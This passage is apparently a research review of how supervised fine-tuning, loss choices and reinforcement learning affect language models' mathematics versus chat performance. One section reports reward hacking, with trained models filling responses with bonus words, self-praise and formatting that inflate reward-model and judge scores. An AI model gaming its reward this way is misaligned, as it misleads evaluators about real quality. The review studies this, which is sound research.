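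That average covers three task benchmarks as well as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so part of LIMA's deficit may come from those tasks rather than chat. The LIMA models also received much less training, about 80 updates at the researchers' batch size and number of passes, compared with roughly 1,600 for Alpaca-Cleaned and 2,300 for Tülu 2. Ren and colleagues showed that short runs can be misleading, although they trained on long reasoning traces.

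In *Infinity Instruct*, Li, Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on increasing amounts of data, starting with the examples that a reward model scored highest. Both task and chat scores kept rising, even as the team added lower-rated examples.

But a large dataset can also be poor. When Li, Du and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations, it won only 4.2 percent of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. It won 28.0 percent when fine-tuned on MAGPIE-Pro, a model-generated dataset.

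For models that can already converse, the amount of ordinary chat data seems to matter little. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 on Baize, a public dialogue collection. GPT-4o then rated the models from 0 to 10 on three chat benchmarks. Models trained on 10,000 random dialogues scored within 0.1 points of those trained on the whole collection, and models trained on 10,000 dialogues chosen for variety and coherence scored slightly higher than both. On one benchmark, however, training on the whole collection lowered both models' ratings by more than half a point compared with no further training.

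About a thousand examples therefore seem enough to teach a base model to respond like an assistant. Its chat quality can still improve beyond that point, but further gains depend more on the quality of the additional responses than on their number.

### Mixing and ordering

Dong and colleagues' models scored slightly lower on both GSM8K and MT-Bench when trained on a mixture of the full datasets than when trained on one dataset alone. GSM8K fell by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and MT-Bench fell by 0.12, 0.40 and 0.56 points, in order of increasing model size. With 1/256 of each dataset, mixing helped instead. For the smallest model, mixing went from helping to hurting somewhere between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data.

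Dong and colleagues interpret this as different kinds of data helping each other when data is scarce and acting as noise when it is plentiful. To check whether the benefit came from mathematics and code within the conversations, they removed the conversations containing either, and the benefit remained. But the comparison did not hold the total amount of data constant. At 1/256 of the full data, the chat-only model saw 336 examples and the mixed model saw 844. Chat scores were rising steeply in this range, so 500 extra conversations might have helped as much as the 500 mathematics and code examples did, but the experiment did not test this.

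In another experiment, the researchers kept the conversations fixed and varied the amount of mathematics and code. MT-Bench scores did not change significantly, even when only about 1,300 conversations were mixed with up to 130,000 other examples. A model can evidently learn to chat from a very small part of its training data. This result fits the 0.12-point drop from mixing at 7 billion parameters better than the larger drops at 13 and 33 billion.

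The models that trained on conversations last provide the best test of transfer in this study. They kept some of their mathematical skill after the chat training, and the smallest scored about 32 on GSM8K, compared with 11 after training on conversations alone. If that skill helped with chat, these models should have beaten the chat-only models on MT-Bench, but they did not do so consistently. Averaged over the three sizes, both versions whose last stage included no mathematics or code scored 6.13, and the chat-only models scored 6.21. MT-Bench includes mathematics questions, which should if anything have favoured the models with more mathematical skill. The result may not extend to current reasoning models, because this study trained 2023 models on short solutions to easy problems.

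Training in stages clearly lowers mathematics scores, because the model forgets some mathematics while learning to chat. Dong and colleagues reduced this forgetting by adding a 256th of the mathematics and code data, about 500 examples, to the conversations in the last stage. The largest model's GSM8K score rose from 44.2 to 56.4, close to the 57.9 it reached when trained on mathematics alone, and its chat score did not fall. Chat scores began to fall when the last stage included a quarter or more of the mathematics and code data.

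*Infinity Instruct* repeats the comparison with far more data. Li, Du and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on about 3 million "foundational" examples (mathematics, code and general knowledge) and on 300,000 conversational ones.

| Training of Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval 2 | Average on mathematics, code and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational data only | 16.0 | 54.4 |
| Chat data only | 23.8 | 43.9 |
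| Both, mixed | 22.3 | 50.9 |
| Foundational data, then chat data | 25.5 | 52.0 |

The two-stage model won 1.7 percentage points more AlpacaEval comparisons than the chat-only model. The researchers conclude that stronger foundational abilities allow stronger conversation, but the evidence for such transfer is weak. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 25 percent has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The two-stage model also saw about eleven times as many examples, and the study includes no control model trained on other text in the first stage. The finished foundational dataset also contains 1.2 million conversational instructions, added to smooth the change between stages. If the earlier version used here also had some, the first stage was partly chat training.

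The effect of training order is clearer than the effect of the foundational data. Training on chat data last scored higher than mixing the data, by 3.2 points on AlpacaEval and 1.1 on the task average. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, chat performance was also usually better when chat data came last, but mathematics scores fell much more unless the last stage included some mathematics data.

Li, Du and colleagues' comparison of public datasets is further evidence that task scores and chat scores can diverge. Evol-Instruct, a set of instructions rewritten by a language model to be harder, raised Llama-3.1-8B's average on mathematics, code and knowledge from 36.0 to 47.6 but produced an AlpacaEval win rate of only 2.0 percent. WildChat, made of real conversations, raised the task average less, to 42.9, but reached 11.4 percent on AlpacaEval. These gaps are large enough to hold despite an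 inconsistency in the paper, which gives two different task averages, 46.0 and 48.9, for the same official Llama assistant.

### A loss that trusts the model

The experiments so far changed the data and kept the standard loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the example. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, kept the data and changed the loss. They studied the family

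$$f_a(p) = \frac{1-p^a}{a}.$$

When $a$ is close to zero, $p^a = e^{a\log p}$ is approximately $1 + a\log p$, so $f_a(p)$ approaches $-\log p$, the standard loss. At $a=1$ the loss is $1-p$, which the researchers call $-p$ because the constant 1 doesn't affect training. Minimising this loss maximises the average probability of the example's tokens, rather than their average log probability.

The losses differ in how hard each token pulls on the model. A model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible token and then converts the logits into probabilities. Raising the correct token's logit $z$ changes its probability at the rate $dp/dz = p(1-p)$. The slope of the loss with respect to $p$ is $-p^{a-1}$. Multiplying the two and dropping the sign gives the strength of the pull:

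$$W_a(p) = p^{a-1}\cdot p(1-p) = p^a(1-p).$$

| Loss | Pull at $p=0.1$ | Pull at $p=0.5$ | Pull at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log p$ ($a \to 0$) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| $-p$ ($a=1$) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| $a=10$ | about $10^{-10}$ | 0.0005 | 0.035 |

Under the standard loss, a token with probability 0.1 produces a gradient, with respect to its logit, nine times as large as a token with probability 0.9. The loss $-p$ multiplies each token's gradient by its probability, which gives more relative weight to tokens the model already considers likely. Tokens at 0.1 and 0.9 then have equal gradients, and tokens at 0.5 have the largest. With $a=10$, the peak moves to 0.91, and unlikely tokens have almost no effect.

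Whether such trust is sensible depends on why a token is unlikely. If a model that is good at mathematics gives a token in a worked solution a probability of 0.01, the writer may have chosen unusual notation, skipped a step or made a mistake. The standard loss still gives that token the most weight. If the subject is new to the model, the unlikely tokens contain what it needs to learn, and $-p$ gives a token with probability 0.01 only a hundredth of the weight it would have under the standard loss.

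Li, Qiu and colleagues tested this on mathematics by training four base models on 67,000 problems from NuminaMath. They averaged the scores over five mathematics benchmarks. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, training on NuminaMath's human-written solutions had made chat worse.

| Base model | Before training | $-\log p$ | $-\log p$, skipping tokens below 0.2 | $-p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 10.6 |
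| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.5 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.0 | 17.0 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.2 | 22.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |

Skipping the unlikely tokens worked about as well as $-p$, good evidence that those tokens caused the trouble. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the researchers traced most of the harm to the least likely tenth of tokens. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had arrived at essentially the same loss as $-p$ in *On the Generalization of SFT*, by comparing SFT with reinforcement learning. After training on 100,000 NuminaMath problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 37.2 with their version and 23.6 with the standard loss.

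The advantage of $-p$ over the standard loss depends on how strong the model already is in the subject. $-p$ did better on mathematics, where the four models gave the solution tokens an average probability of about 0.8 before training. On medical questions, where the average was between 0.5 and 0.6, the two losses performed about equally. On puzzles that require reading words drawn with keyboard characters, the average was between 0.01 and 0.07, and $-p$ failed completely. Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.2 percent of the puzzles after training with the standard loss and none after training with $-p$.

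Another experiment suggests that errors in the examples are one cause. On a set of science questions with clean answers, Qwen2.5-14B scored 95.0 percent with the standard loss and 93.4 percent with $-p$. After Li, Qiu and colleagues corrupted some of the training answers, its score fell to 27.0 percent with the standard loss but only to 91.6 percent with $-p$.

### The same loss on conversations

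Li, Qiu and colleagues built a chat training set of about 140,000 examples, 70,000 from a Magpie dataset and the rest from Evol-Instruct. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 base models for one epoch, one with each loss, and compared the two versions directly on AlpacaEval 2's prompts. The win rates are for the version trained with $-p$.

| Base model | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, raw | Learning rate | Batch size |
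|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 0.00005 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.6 | 49.0 | 0.000002 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.5 | 57.1 | 0.000001 | 2 |

With 805 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.8 points, so the win rates of the smallest and largest models clearly differ from 50 percent. The result at 7 billion parameters is a tie. Length doesn't explain the pattern, because correcting for it changes each win rate by at most one point. The researchers do not name the judge model.

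They present this as a change in model size alone, but the training settings changed too. The learning rate was 50 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest, and the largest model received four times as many updates because its batches were smaller. Pilot runs with one model in each setting had shown little sensitivity to the learning rate, which makes this less worrying. Even so, attributing the whole reversal to size would require running all three sizes with the same settings.

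The evidence for this explanation is also weaker for chat than for mathematics, because Li, Qiu and colleagues measured the probability their models assigned to the mathematical, medical and puzzle data but report no such figure for the conversations. It is plausible that a larger base model already assigns high probability to more of what a good assistant would write, so its remaining low-probability tokens are mostly noise. A smaller model would still have to learn the assistant's style from low-probability tokens. The experiment is consistent with this account but does not test it directly.

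The researchers trained separate models on mathematics and on chat and tested no model on both, so these results don't show that mathematical ability carries over to conversation. The benefit of the training method does carry over at 14 billion parameters, where it helps both mathematics and chat, but not at 3 billion. In a separate series of mathematics runs with ordinary Qwen2.5 base models, $-p$ had a modest advantage at 3 billion parameters, which grew with model size up to 32 billion. A developer who chose the loss for a 3-billion-parameter assistant by its mathematics scores would therefore have picked the one that did worse at chat.

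Scoring the mathematics models on chat would be a more direct test. The standard loss trains hardest on tokens to which the base model gives low probability, and in NuminaMath those may include the terse phrasing that makes a model worse at chat. If so, the $-p$ loss might both improve mathematics and preserve chat quality.

The $-p$ loss has a weakness that might matter for chat. It takes its weights from the model being trained, so tokens that start out likely gain influence and tokens that start out unlikely lose it. *PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports this feedback in training on medical questions, where the probability of the initially favoured tokens rose almost to 1 and that of the least favoured fell towards 0. Taking the weights from a frozen copy of the starting model avoided the feedback. On mathematics, this raised the share of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved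 at least once in 16 attempts by 14.8 percentage points, which suggests that its responses stayed more varied. Variety is also useful in conversation and creative writing, but the *PriFT* experiments cover only mathematics, code and medicine.

Other researchers have changed the weights in the opposite direction. The survey by Yu and colleagues lists some methods that train only on tokens the model finds likely and others that train only on tokens with the highest loss. If the best choice depends on how well a model knows the data, as Li, Qiu and colleagues argue, both kinds of method could work on the data their inventors chose.

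### Learning from the prompt as well

Instruction tuning normally calculates the loss on the response alone. In 2024, Shi and colleagues proposed including the prompt with equal weight, a method they call instruction modelling. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, it helps mainly when there are few examples, or when prompts are long and responses short. To test the options between these two extremes, Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompts a weight $\lambda_p$ and responses a weight $\lambda_r$:

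$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\left[\lambda_p \sum_{\text{prompt}} \log p + \lambda_r \sum_{\text{response}} \log p\right],$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens with a non-zero weight. The standard loss has $\lambda_p=0$ and $\lambda_r=1$. They tried 35 combinations with each of five base models and three datasets, which required 525 training runs.

The best combination of weights beat the standard loss by an average of 6.55 percent, but luck inflates this figure somewhat because the researchers chose the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks on which they report the gain. The gain was below 5 percent in nine of the 15 pairs of model and dataset. Equal weights, as in instruction modelling, were best in only one pair.

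The best loss weights differed between benchmarks. For AlpacaEval they averaged 0.36 on the prompt and 0.64 on the response, and for MT-Bench 0.23 and 0.55. For IFEval, which checks whether responses meet precise constraints, they were 0.48 and 0.43. Learning to predict prompts may make a model pay more attention to the request, while learning from responses teaches it how to answer well. For BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, the best weights were 0.17 and 0.61, closer to MT-Bench's than to IFEval's, so the differences do not follow a general split between tasks and chat.

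Training on prompts alone, without any responses, separated the two kinds of score more sharply. With Tülu 2's large and varied data, this training improved the base models on the task benchmarks and MT-Bench but not on AlpacaEval.

NEFTune, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2023, had the opposite effect, raising chat scores without improving reasoning. It adds random noise during SFT to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input tokens inside the model. Chatterjee and colleagues summarise its results as better responses but no gains on a standard collection of task benchmarks. The responses were evaluated on AlpacaEval before that benchmark corrected for length, so longer responses may account for part of the improvement.

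### Conditions and outcomes

The rows below use different benchmarks, so their sizes are not comparable with one another.

| Condition | Effect on task scores | Effect on chat scores |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems only, 7–33 billion parameters | Best mathematics scores | Far below training on conversations |
| More data of the same kind | Mathematics keeps improving | Fast gains up to about 1,300 conversations, then slow; good data can keep helping |
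| A few hundred examples of each kind, mixed | Gain over one kind alone | Gain over chat alone, perhaps from the larger total |
| Large datasets, mixed | Small loss against one kind alone | Small loss against chat alone, greater in larger models |
| Task data first, chat data last | Partial forgetting, which a few hundred reminders reduce | No consistent gain over chat alone |
| $-p$ instead of $-\log p$, on mathematics | Large gain if the model knows the subject well | Not measured |
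| $-p$ instead of $-\log p$, on conversations | Not measured | Worse at 3 billion parameters, equal at 7, better at 14 |
| Loss on prompts only, large varied dataset | Gain over the base model | Gain on MT-Bench, none on AlpacaEval |
| Noise in the embeddings (NEFTune) | No gain | Gain, possibly in part from length |

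## Controlled experiments: rewarding reasoning on chat prompts

Training on mathematics is an indirect way to improve conversation. A developer can instead have a model write a reasoning trace before it answers ordinary requests, and reward the model for the quality of the answer. Bhaskar and colleagues call this reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking. The table compares its objective with those of the two methods it combines.

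| Method | What the model writes | What training maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training | A response $y$ | $\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,]$ |
| Verifiable rewards | A trace $z$, then a response $y$ | $\mathbb{E}[\,\mathbf{1}\{y=y^*\}\,]$ |
| Model-rewarded thinking | A trace $z$, then a response $y$ | $\mathbb{E}[\,r(x,y)\,]$ |

The reward model scores only the response, not the trace. But the model being trained generates both together, so when GRPO reinforces a good response, it also reinforces the trace that led to it. Ways of planning that tend to lead to good responses therefore become more common. When the reward model scored the trace and the response together instead, the average over seven benchmarks fell from 42.1 to 36.4. Reward models are trained on finished responses, so they probably don't score rough plans reliably.

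### The models and their controls

The experiments used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. None of the four models wrote traces in the required format, so most runs began with a warm start of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The training data were responses to about 6,000 prompts from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote out a plan before each response. These plans stood in for Gemini's actual reasoning, which Google doesn't release. GRPO then ran for 120 updates on about 7,500 real user requests, with eight responses to each.

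Each thinking model had a control trained with the same prompts, reward model and number of updates. The control's warm start used the same Gemini responses with the plans deleted. In two further pairs, the researchers skipped the warm start and applied GRPO directly to the base models.

This kind of control can still plan a little in its visible response. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that one update rewarding only correct answers shifted Qwen3-8B towards its thinking mode. If chat rewards have a similar effect, which the study did not test, the comparison understates how much thinking contributes.

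### Most of the gain comes from the chat reward

The table gives the mean of WildBench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2. Each cell lists the control first, then the thinking model.

| Starting model | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Lead of the thinking model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 11.5 | 32.1 / 35.4 | 4.4, then 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 / 18.8 | 31.0 / 34.7 | 6.8, then 3.7 |
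| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 / 19.4 | 35.8 / 44.0 | 0.9, then 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 / 21.1 | 31.8 / 39.2 | 4.0, then 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no warm start | −28.4 / −28.7 | 9.8 / 15.6 | −0.3, then 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no warm start | −19.8 / −20.8 | 23.5 / 29.0 | −1.0, then 5.5 |

The Llama control, which wrote no reasoning traces, gained 25 points from training on the chat reward. The thinking model led it by 4.4 points before GRPO and by 3.3 points afterward. For both warm-started base models, the lead came from imitating Gemini's plans, and reinforcement learning narrowed it. The instruction-tuned models show the opposite pattern. In the runs without a warm start, the whole lead arose during GRPO, so a model can learn to plan usefully from the reward alone.

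The leads are modest but consistent. Bhaskar and colleagues repeated all six comparisons with DPO and with PPO. In the resulting 18 pairs, the thinking model has the higher chat average in 17 and ties in one.

Other choices mattered as much as thinking or more. The thinking model built on base Llama scored 32.2 instead of 35.4 when trained on prompts from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset of simpler requests. It scored 25.5 when trained on a random sample of the Tülu 3 data, which contains a lot of mathematics and many attempts to get around safety training. That 10-point loss is three times the lead from thinking. The number of prompts had a smaller effect. The thinking model trained on 2,000 requests scored 32.1, the same as the control trained on the full set.

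The reward model made the largest difference. With ArmoRM, a weaker reward model, the control scored 8.8 and the thinking model 14.8. With a newer version of the default reward model, Skywork, they scored 33.1 and 39.0. Thinking added about 6 points with either reward model, while switching from ArmoRM to the newer Skywork added about 24.

### The same pattern in an earlier study

Wu, Lan and colleagues had already tried the idea with a simpler algorithm in *Thinking LLMs* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and prompted it to write its thoughts before each response. For each instruction, the model generated eight outputs, and a reward model scored the responses without seeing the thoughts. The best and worst outputs, including their thoughts, became a training pair for DPO. The researchers repeated this for up to four rounds, with 5,000 new instructions in each. They also trained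 a control model the same way, but had it respond without writing thoughts first.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.9 | 20.6 |
| The same, asked to think first | 17.3 | 14.1 |
| Trained to respond directly | 48.4 | 33.0 |
| Trained to think first | 52.5 | 37.3 |

The preference reward again accounted for most of the gain, adding 23.5 points on AlpacaEval, while thinking added 4.1. The 4.1 points are the difference between the two models' best rounds. The thinking model was behind after one round, led by 7.3 points in round three, and led by 2.4 in round four.

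GPT-4 judged responses to held-out instructions in 20 categories, and the thinking model gained in several that involve little formal reasoning, such as marketing, health and translation. Performance got worse in mathematics, which made up only 2.2 percent of the training instructions. The original model solved 69.7 percent of GSM8K word problems when told to output only the number, while a model trained to respond directly solved 51.3 percent and models trained to think solved even fewer.

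In both studies, asking a model to think before it had been trained to do so lowered its chat scores. When Bhaskar and colleagues asked the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to plan before answering, its AlpacaEval score fell from 42.0 to 21.8 and its WildBench score from 16.3 to −14.5. Developers have tuned such models heavily to answer immediately, so the benefit of a reasoning trace on chat has to come from training.

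A theoretical result suggests why the starting point matters. In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) study a simplified agent that can either act or spend a step thinking. They prove that a training step replaces an action with a thought only if the agent, as it currently behaves, would get more reward after that thought than before it. A chat model that initially does worse with a trace might therefore learn to skip it if allowed to. Wu, Lan and colleagues prevented this by treating outputs in the wrong format as failures. A warm start avoids the problem by making the model better with a trace before reinforcement learning begins.

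### What thinking did not improve

Bhaskar and colleagues found mixed results outside chat. On IFBench, the test of unusual constraints, the thinking model built on base Llama scored 15.6, below its control's 17.7. The other three warm-started thinking models beat their controls by 1 to 3 points, but both instruction-tuned models still finished below their original scores. On the easier IFEval, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 75.6 to 57.1 with thinking, a larger drop than its control's.

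On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU knowledge test, the thinking version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.3, compared with 72.8 for its control. Both instruction-tuned models also scored slightly lower with thinking. The newer Skywork reward model gave base Llama its best chat average, but the thinking model's MMLU-Redux score fell from 61.1 after the warm start to 47.7. This is an exception to the researchers' claim that a strong reward model can preserve such scores while improving chat.

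Learning to reason about chat also did little for mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of hard competition problems, the two models scored within a point of each other in three of the four warm-started pairs, and the control led by 5.4 points in the fourth. Chat and math performance diverged most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With warm start, thinking and GRPO, its chat average rose from 23.1 to 39.2 while its MATH-500 score fell from 74.6 to 65.0.

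### Length, reward hacking and human judges

Longer responses can't explain the thinking models' lead. During GRPO on base Llama, the average response grew by 166 words in the control and 170 in the thinking model. Length may explain part of the much larger gain both models made from the chat reward, although the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard v2 scores include corrections for length or style.

The thinking models used more tokens in total because their traces averaged about 260 tokens, though this is short compared with the thousands common in mathematics. Cutting traces off before 128 tokens lowered the chat average from 35.4 to 27.2, below the control. Prompting the model to reconsider any plan shorter than 513 tokens raised the average to 37.5. The drop from truncation mainly shows that the model answers poorly from an incomplete plan, since it had never been trained with truncated traces.

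Both kinds of model exploited the reward, but in different ways. When responses earned a bonus for the word "absolutely", 96 percent of the thinking model's responses contained it after 70 updates, compared with 19 percent of the control's, though the control caught up by update 100. With the normal reward, the control added about seven bullet points per response and the thinking model three. The share of responses that praised themselves, as in "Here is a comprehensive response", rose by 22 percentage points for the thinking model and 11 for the control. The share that closed by offering further help rose by 23 points for the thinking model and 18 for the control. If an LLM judge gives higher scores to responses with such phrases, they inflate the measured benefit of thinking, and correcting for length or formatting would not remove the effect.

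Human judges are therefore an important check, but the one human evaluation was small. Judges blindly ranked responses to 50 prompts drawn from WildBench by the thinking model built on base Llama, its control, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The thinking model beat its control on 62 percent of prompts. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 75 percent, so the result agrees with the LLM judges but could be chance.

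The results for the third model, which has 70 billion parameters, give more cause for doubt. On the full WildBench, the LLM judge scored it at 16.3 and the control at 33.2. In the blind ranking, however, it beat the control on 60 percent of prompts, even though its answers were often very short. This too could be chance. But the control's high score comes from the chat reward alone, which accounts for the largest part of the gain in these experiments. If people do not share the judge's opinion of the control, that part of the gain is smaller than it looks.

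### Chat and mathematics in one run

To test whether the two aims compete, Bhaskar and colleagues trained each of the two warm-started Llama models in three ways: on about 7,100 chat requests, on about 8,200 mathematics problems with verifiable rewards, or on batches that alternated between the two. They chose mathematics problems that at least one of the models solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time. Every run had 120 updates. Each table cell lists the control first, then the thinking model.

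| Training after the warm start | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 / 18.8 | 26.8 / 29.7 | −10.6 / −1.6 |
| Chat only | 18.8 / 19.4 | 46.7 / 52.3 | 33.2 / 38.1 |
| Chat and mathematics | 21.4 / 24.0 | 36.6 / 39.0 | 28.8 / 33.2 |
| Mathematics only | 21.5 / 24.7 | 25.3 / 28.5 | −7.4 / −1.8 |

The last row reports one of the most direct tests of transfer available, because the model could already hold a conversation, learned from its own responses, and trained only on mathematics. The thinking model's MATH-500 score rose by 5.9 points, and its chat scores did not change. But the model is weak at mathematics and its gain was small, so a longer run on a stronger model might have shown some transfer to chat.

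Mixed training kept nearly all of the improvement in mathematics and much of the improvement in chat. The thinking model scored 5 points lower on WildBench and 13 lower on AlpacaEval than it did with chat-only training. One obvious reason is that only half of its 120 updates used chat requests. A run that trained the thinking model on 4,000 chat requests and no mathematics allows a rough check. It scored 48.5 on AlpacaEval and 37.4 on WildBench, well above the mixed run's 39.0 and 33.2. If it made a single pass through its data, it had about as many chat updates as the mixed run. The mathematics would then have interfered somewhat with learning to chat, at least as measured by AlpacaEval.

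The competition between reasoning and chat is mild, since one run improved both. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a 2026 survey, describes a study with a more favourable result, which found that combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with graded criteria for open questions worked better than either reward alone.

### Checklists, rubrics and reference answers

Several groups have replaced the reward model's single score with explicit criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, have a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. If $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

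$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

For the week of dinners described at the start of this report, a rubric might have two essential criteria with weight 1 each, that the plan has seven dinners and that the child's dinners contain no fish. An important criterion, with weight 0.7, could be that weekday recipes take under twenty minutes, and an optional one, with weight 0.3, that the plan reuses leftovers. A plan that fails only on cooking time earns $2.3/3 \approx 0.77$. If the only criterion is that the final answer is correct, the formula becomes an ordinary verifiable reward. Rubrics thus connect the two kinds of training, though a language model still has to decide whether a response meets each criterion.

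Gunjal and colleagues tested the method on medicine and science. In one experiment they trained a model on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations graded against doctors' criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others. The model scored 23.9 percent when the judge used in training simply marked each response out of 10, 31.7 percent when the judge also saw a reference answer, and 35.9 percent when it saw a rubric of criteria derived from the reference answer. HealthBench favours models trained with rubrics because it also grades with them. But rubric training also raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7 percent relative to training with the simple mark.

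For general requests, the closest equivalent is the checklist method of Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They generated checklists for 130,000 real user requests and had a 72-billion-parameter model score responses on each item, supplemented by a program when code could check the item exactly. They then used DPO, without reasoning traces, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. FollowBench in the table measures how often a response meets every constraint in a request.

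| Source of the reward | IFEval, strict | FollowBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 36.2 | 42.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 69.5 | 41.5 | 50.3 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 70.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 |
| Checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 37.1 | 48.4 |

The paper's title holds for constraint following, which got worse with both reward models. On the two chat benchmarks, training with the Skywork model gave better results. A developer who chose the reward by chat scores alone would get an assistant that stand-ins for human raters prefer but that follows instructions less reliably.

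On Bhaskar and colleagues' own chat benchmarks, the checklist model averaged 24.7, while their thinking model, trained from the same starting model, averaged 39.2. They attribute the difference to their reward model, but the training algorithm may account for much of it, because their own control averaged 21.3 when trained with DPO and 31.8 with GRPO.

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) rewards the model for responses close in meaning to a reference answer, measured by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This uses the same data as SFT but lets the model choose its own wording. Qwen2.5-7B won 21.0 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons after SFT, 26.3 percent after training with this reward instead, and 30.7 percent after both in turn. As with the checklists, chat improved without any reasoning traces. On GSM8K, SFT lowered the base model's score from 81.5 to 78.5, while the similarity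 reward raised it to 83.5. SFT used a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain some of the drop.

### Thinking and writing in 2026

Later results for thinking in its usual form are less encouraging on open-ended writing. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared released Qwen3 and DeepSeek models with their non-thinking counterparts. Thinking raised scores by 0.3 to 1.2 percent on two writing benchmarks, compared with 7 to 11 percent on MATH-500. The measured gain depends heavily on the writing test, since Qwen3-8B gained less than one point out of 100 on WritingBench, while Alibaba reported a gain of ten points for the same model on Creative Writing v3.

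These models learned to think mainly on checkable problems, and that thinking carries over poorly to writing tasks. Liu and colleagues found that the traces for writing contained mostly subgoal-setting, with little of the checking and backtracking that helped on mathematics. They built 3,000 training examples in which a model drafts a text, notices faults that a judge has pointed out, and revises it. SFT on these examples raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 71.8 to 80.7, and reinforcement learning on the final text raised it to 82.2.

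An extra reward for the trace brought the score to 83.8. Bhaskar and colleagues found that scoring the trace does harm, but they used a different reward, giving the whole trace to a reward model built for finished responses. In *R2-Write*, a language model checks each self-correction and rewards it only if the fault is real, the proposed change fits the task's criteria, and the final text includes it. The trace gets no reward if the text loses to a reference answer. There was no matched model trained to write without thinking, so the 12-point gain combines the effects of revision and of training on writing.

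Thinking may not help with simple requests. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with 72 domains in which thinking adds little or nothing, and notes that it can make answers to plain factual questions worse. Wu, Lan and colleagues reported gains on general knowledge, but their model was trained to think about such questions, and its traces on them became relatively short.

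## Measurements inside the models: why chat quality drops or survives

Training on mathematics lowered chat quality in some of these experiments and had no effect on it in others. Several groups have tried to explain the difference by measuring what training changes inside a model. Most suspect that training does harm when it moves the model too far from its starting point, but they disagree about how to measure that distance and what keeps it small. They usually test for damage with task benchmarks, so there is little direct evidence about chat.

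### How far training moves the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Huan and colleagues ran the same prompts through their models before and after training on mathematics. They reduced each layer's hidden states to two coordinates with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They averaged the coordinates over all layers and measured how far this average moved between the two runs.

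| Model trained from Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics prompts | Other reasoning prompts | Non-reasoning prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |
| SFT with traces | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| SFT without traces | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, thinking off | 40.4 | 13.9 | 129.8 |

The size of a model's shift does not by itself show whether the model got better or worse. Reinforcement learning moved the model least on all three kinds of prompt. On non-reasoning prompts, SFT with traces moved it hardly any farther, but that model's average score fell by about 25 points while the reinforcement-learning model's rose. SFT without traces moved the model three times as far, yet its score fell less, by about 17 points. Alibaba's own assistant moved farthest of all and follows instructions best.

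The released models in the audit don't fit the pattern either. OpenThinker2-7B and s1.1-7B both started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On non-reasoning prompts, OpenThinker2-7B shifted by 5,486 and s1.1-7B by only 206, but s1.1-7B had a much worse Transferability Index (−166, compared with −35 for OpenThinker2-7B).

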